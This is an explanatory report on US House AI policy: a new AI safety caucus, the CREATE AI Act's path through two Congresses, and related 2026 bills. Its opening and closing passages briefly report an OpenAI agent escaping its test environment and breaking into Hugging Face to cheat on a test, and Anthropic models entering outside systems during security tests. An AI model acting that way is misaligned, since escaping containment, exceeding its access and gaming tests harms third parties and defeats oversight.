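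On 19 November 2026, California Democrat George Whitesides, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran and Beyer launched another caucus, the bipartisan House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, after a series of alarming incidents. That July, an experimental OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on a test. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its own models had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests.

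Like the older caucus, the new one will hold briefings, calling in developers, outside experts and officials after a serious incident. But it also plans to write and endorse bills, campaign in public, and give members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way to influence AI policy, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). Beyer, who also co-chairs the older caucus, said Congress could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before adopting safeguards.

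Eight former task force members, including Beyer, Obernolte and Lieu, joined the new caucus at its launch. So did three of the older caucus's four leaders, all but the departing Michael McCaul. The new caucus is less evenly balanced between the parties than the task force was. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Counting the three co-chairs, eight of 29 are Republicans.

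The new caucus will have the same difficulty with its teachers as the old one, and it may be worse. After an incident like the one in July, the people who know most about what went wrong will usually work for the company whose AI caused it.

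## The CREATE AI Act, a caucus bill before and after the task force

In 2023 the four leaders of the AI Caucus introduced the CREATE AI Act, which some of them later brought to the task force. The bill would make permanent the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared federal supply of computing power, data and tools for AI researchers. No other proposal has such clear links to both bodies, though the bill also had plenty of support elsewhere by the time the task force took it up.

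### What the NAIRR would supply

Eshoo argued that only a few large technology companies had the computing power that AI research needs. The NAIRR would give some of it to people outside those companies, namely researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits and federally funded bodies. Barnabi, in *AI Caucus introduces legislation to ‘spur groundbreaking scientific research’*, lists four things they would get:

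- computing, including open-source software and controlled access to AI models
- data, including curated datasets and a shared data commons
- training, teaching materials and user support
- testbeds, meaning settings in which researchers can try out AI systems, with a joint project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards

Beyer has sometimes made the plan sound much bigger than it is. In January 2025 he told Federal News Network that the government would build a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, "available to every American citizen". The services in the 2023 bill do not include such a model, and most citizens are not among the bill's intended users. The bill's full name, Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence, can give the same false impression.

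### From Eshoo's 2020 bill to the Science Committee

Congress began with a group to plan the NAIRR. Eshoo introduced a bill to create one in 2020, and Congress passed it as part of that year's defence authorization act. Experts from universities, government and industry then worked out how the country could build, run and sustain a "national research cloud". They delivered their plan in January 2023. (Confusingly, they were also called a task force, but they had nothing to do with the House task force of 2024.)

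The NAIRR became a project of the AI Caucus's leadership on 28 July 2023, when Eshoo, McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte introduced the CREATE AI Act. It had not been one in 2020, because Eshoo was not yet a leader of the caucus. The bill followed many of the planners' recommendations, and four senators, two from each party, introduced a companion bill.

The four House sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. McCaul stressed staying ahead of American adversaries, while Obernolte wanted students and entrepreneurs to have tools that big companies already had. Eshoo talked about AI that was safe and inclusive as well as competitive. Beyer said the NAIRR would be a fantastic resource for "even students like me". A bill that provides research tools can satisfy all these aims, which a bill restricting AI companies probably could not.

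The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, launched a pilot version of the NAIRR on 24 January 2024, four weeks before Johnson and Jeffries announced the task force. By then the NAIRR existed in pilot form, and members had to decide whether to keep it.

The House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, approved an amended version by voice vote at a markup on 11 September 2024, where it also considered eight other AI bills. In his opening statement, the chair, Frank Lucas, recalled Speaker Johnson's remarks at the launch of the task force and told members that the nine bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements".

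Obernolte and Lieu had their own bill on the list, H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. It would have set up a centre to study how robust, resilient and safe AI systems are and help develop standards for them. The committee approved it too. Beyer later said the whole task force had agreed to put NIST's existing AI Safety Institute into law, and H.R. 9497 came closest to doing that among the nine bills.

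### What the task force did with the bill

Obernolte, who chaired the task force, publicly promoted the CREATE AI Act, which he had helped introduce as a leader of the caucus. In the autumn of 2024 he said at a Politico event that the task force had recently discussed 13 bills it might support, and that he thought all of them could become law that year. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he put the CREATE AI Act at the top of the list.

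He also wanted every member to sign the report, which made it harder to endorse particular bills. According to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024), the members named none because they disagreed over wording and the attempt became counterproductive. The omitted bills included two that Obernolte had sponsored with colleagues. One, written with Lieu, would have offered prizes for solving hard problems with AI, and the other, led by Deborah Ross of North Carolina, dealt with reporting AI incidents.

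Beyer described the report differently. The day it was released, he said it "recommends codifying" the NAIRR (putting it into law) and that the CREATE AI Act would do this. Barnabi quotes his full statement in *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations*. The next month, Beyer told Federal News Network that the report recommended many pieces of legislation. He was sponsoring the CREATE AI Act, so he had a reason to stress how well it matched the report.

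### Caucus influence or support that was already broad?

The case for caucus influence rests mostly on overlapping membership. Three of the bill's four original House sponsors joined the task force, and one of them led it and gave the bill top priority. If the four caucus leaders had never worked together, the House might have had no NAIRR bill ready in 2024, or one with fewer Republican supporters.

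But the bill had gained support far beyond the caucus's leaders before the task force reported. Open States' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) lists 69 sponsors, about one in six House members. Committees in both chambers had approved the bill. Its early backers included Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic, which both already had enough computing power.

Eleven organisations also urged congressional leaders to pass the bill, along with H.R. 9497 and others, in SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024). Besides SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, the signers included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the extreme dangers of AI, and a Catholic social justice lobby. They presented the NAIRR partly as a safety measure, since researchers need computing power to study new models and their risks.

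Some of this support came through the caucus. SeedAI, which planned forums with the caucus, backed the bill in 2023. So did the Information Technology Industry Council, whose president had appeared with John Delaney at the caucus's first briefing. Both still endorsed the bill in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). It is harder to credit the caucus with the Senate version or the National Science Foundation's pilot.

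The task force would probably have supported the NAIRR in some form without the caucus, because it was looking for proposals that its 24 members could accept and this one was popular. The caucus's leaders more plausibly affected which version the members discussed and how much priority they gave it. Even that influence depended heavily on Obernolte, who was interested in AI research long before he joined the caucus.

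### A second attempt, in 2025 and 2026

The House never voted on H.R. 5077. Beyer said in January 2025 that about eight AI bills had left the Science Committee unanimously but that "there wasn't time" for them on the floor. Four months later he blamed "strange but real reasons", according to Nextgov. Axios had attributed the inaction to members having little political incentive to finish AI bills just before Republicans took control of the Senate and White House. The task force report came out with only about two weeks of that Congress left, too late to help much.

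Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors had to start again. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Obernolte Optimistic CREATE AI Act Can Clear Congress*, Obernolte said early in 2025 that he was "really optimistic" about passing AI legislation. He replaced Eshoo, who had left the House, as the bill's sponsor, with Beyer as his Democratic partner.

| | H.R. 5077 | H.R. 2385 |
|---|---|---|
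| Introduced | 28 July 2023 | 26 March 2025 |
| Led by | Eshoo, McCaul, Beyer, Obernolte | Obernolte, Beyer |
| Total sponsors | 69 | 35 |
| Science Committee | Approved by voice vote, 11 September 2024 | Approved 29–0, 25 June 2026 |
| Vote of the full House | None | None by early September 2026 |

LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democrats and nine Republicans as sponsors of the new bill, about half as many sponsors as the old one had. The smaller number probably does not reflect opposition, given the committee's vote.

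The committee took 15 months to mark up the bill. In May 2025, more than a year before the markup, Beyer said that members had reintroduced all of the previous Congress's AI bills but that no committee had considered any of them. He blamed spending fights and other business, and hoped for progress "in the next couple of months", MeriTalk reported.

The 2026 markup covered ten AI bills, and the House Science Committee said none drew more than one vote against. Four had the same names as bills from the 2024 markup. The changes to the CREATE AI Act were small. Obernolte offered a technical rewrite, and Valerie Foushee, a former task force colleague, added a requirement that the NAIRR's resources work with one another. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, credited the original bill to Eshoo and said it had been "ready for the finish line last congress". Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member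 Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, looked forward to finally moving the programme beyond its pilot.

The main idea of H.R. 9497 reappeared the same day in H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte introduced with Foushee and the committee's new chair, Brian Babin. The bill would give a legal basis to the federal centre that measures the risks of advanced AI systems, and the committee approved it 29–0. But Obernolte withdrew two amendments that would have raised the centre's authorized funding to $100 million and let it hire enough technical experts to do its job. The committee's summary gives no reason, but members may find it harder to agree on the centre's funding than on its legal basis.

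LegiScan's record, which runs to early September 2026, lists no action on the CREATE AI Act after the June vote. At that point the bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, as H.R. 5077 did two years earlier, so little time remains as of December 2026.

### The fourteen bills that every member endorsed

Beyer has said that all 24 task force members endorsed 14 specific proposals. He did not list them in the interviews where he mentioned them, and the full list does not appear to be public. The 13 bills that Obernolte mentioned in the autumn of 2024 were still only under consideration, although the two lists may overlap almost completely. MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen*, published for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a separate list of twelve bills that the group chose itself,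 including one on permits for energy projects.

Beyer's own remarks identify three of the fourteen with varying confidence:

- The CREATE AI Act is the safest, since he has named it repeatedly as a task force recommendation.
- He described another, endorsed by all 24 members, that would make federal agencies and their contractors follow the best current AI standards. This is probably the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, of which he was a lead cosponsor.
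- The unanimous proposal to put the AI Safety Institute into law is probably H.R. 9497, or something close to it.

Caucus leaders had a leading part in all three bills, but that count is misleading because Beyer, one of those leaders, naturally talked about bills he had worked on.

The nine bills from the September 2024 markup are a better sample, assuming that most of the eight or so Beyer mentioned were among them. Task force members were named sponsors of six, including two that had caucus leaders as named sponsors, the CREATE AI Act and H.R. 9497. Among the others, Haley Stevens had one on small businesses, and Rich McCormick had one on screening synthetic DNA orders for biological dangers. If the fourteen were roughly similar, caucus leaders supplied a few of the task force's favourite bills and other task force members supplied more.

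### Where former colleagues agreed and split in 2026

On 27 April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act to try to revive the task force's work in a single bill. It combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many drawn from the report's recommendations, and covered voluntary standards, AI education, federal use of AI, whistleblowers and deepfakes. It would also expand access to "shared research resources", which sound much like the NAIRR (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026).

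"It is not designed to be controversial," Lieu told CNBC, in an interview his office republished as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The two men mostly avoided controversy by collecting bills that already had sponsors from both parties. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the package thoughtful, but MacKenzie also quotes him warning that it was "not a justification for the preemption of state laws". Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, was the question critics thought the task force had avoided deciding, and the package gave the two men no reason to address it.

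A package this broad also has a practical problem, because many committees can claim part of it. At the press conference for the task force's report, Bill Foster said that his proposal for visas for foreign science students had "overwhelming bipartisan support", but that disputes over jurisdiction kept getting in the way. Two months after Lieu and Obernolte introduced their package, the Science Committee was approving its ten AI bills one at a time.

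By then Obernolte had moved on to the harder question of how to regulate AI. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan, who had not served on the task force, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override some state laws and set federal rules on the most serious risks from AI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Scott Franklin, a Republican who had served on the task force, supported the draft and said it would build on the task force's work. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would hold American companies back against China. Lieu and Foushee declined to support the draft, and Lieu was also backing the GUARDRAILS Act to defend state AI laws. Groups representing industry, civil society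 and labour all opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which still described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

Despite the split, Foushee and Obernolte were working together on another bill, H.R. 9363, that same month. They could agree on studying and measuring AI, as the task force had, even though they disagreed about who should regulate it and how strictly.

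On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and Franklin among its five original cosponsors. It would apply only to the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. They would have to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill is closer than the June draft to the incremental approach the task force preferred, but it goes well beyond the voluntary standards in the April package. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors want uniform national standards in place of differing state rules, so part of the argument over state laws continues.

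On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer led a letter asking House leaders to respond urgently to recent AI incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agent on Hugging Face. Six of the ten signers had been on the task force: Beyer, Obernolte, Lieu, Franklin, Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Three months earlier, Franklin and Lieu had taken opposite sides on Obernolte's draft, and Jacobs had once worried that talk of AI threatening humanity distracted from present harms. In the letter, all three described the incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

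The signers could agree partly because their request left room for different bills. They wanted the House to take up bills that committees had already approved and to move quickly on others that were ready for committee. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes them as saying that committees had already reported "dozens of bipartisan bills". The CREATE AI Act had committee approval for the second Congress in a row, after a 29–0 vote in June.
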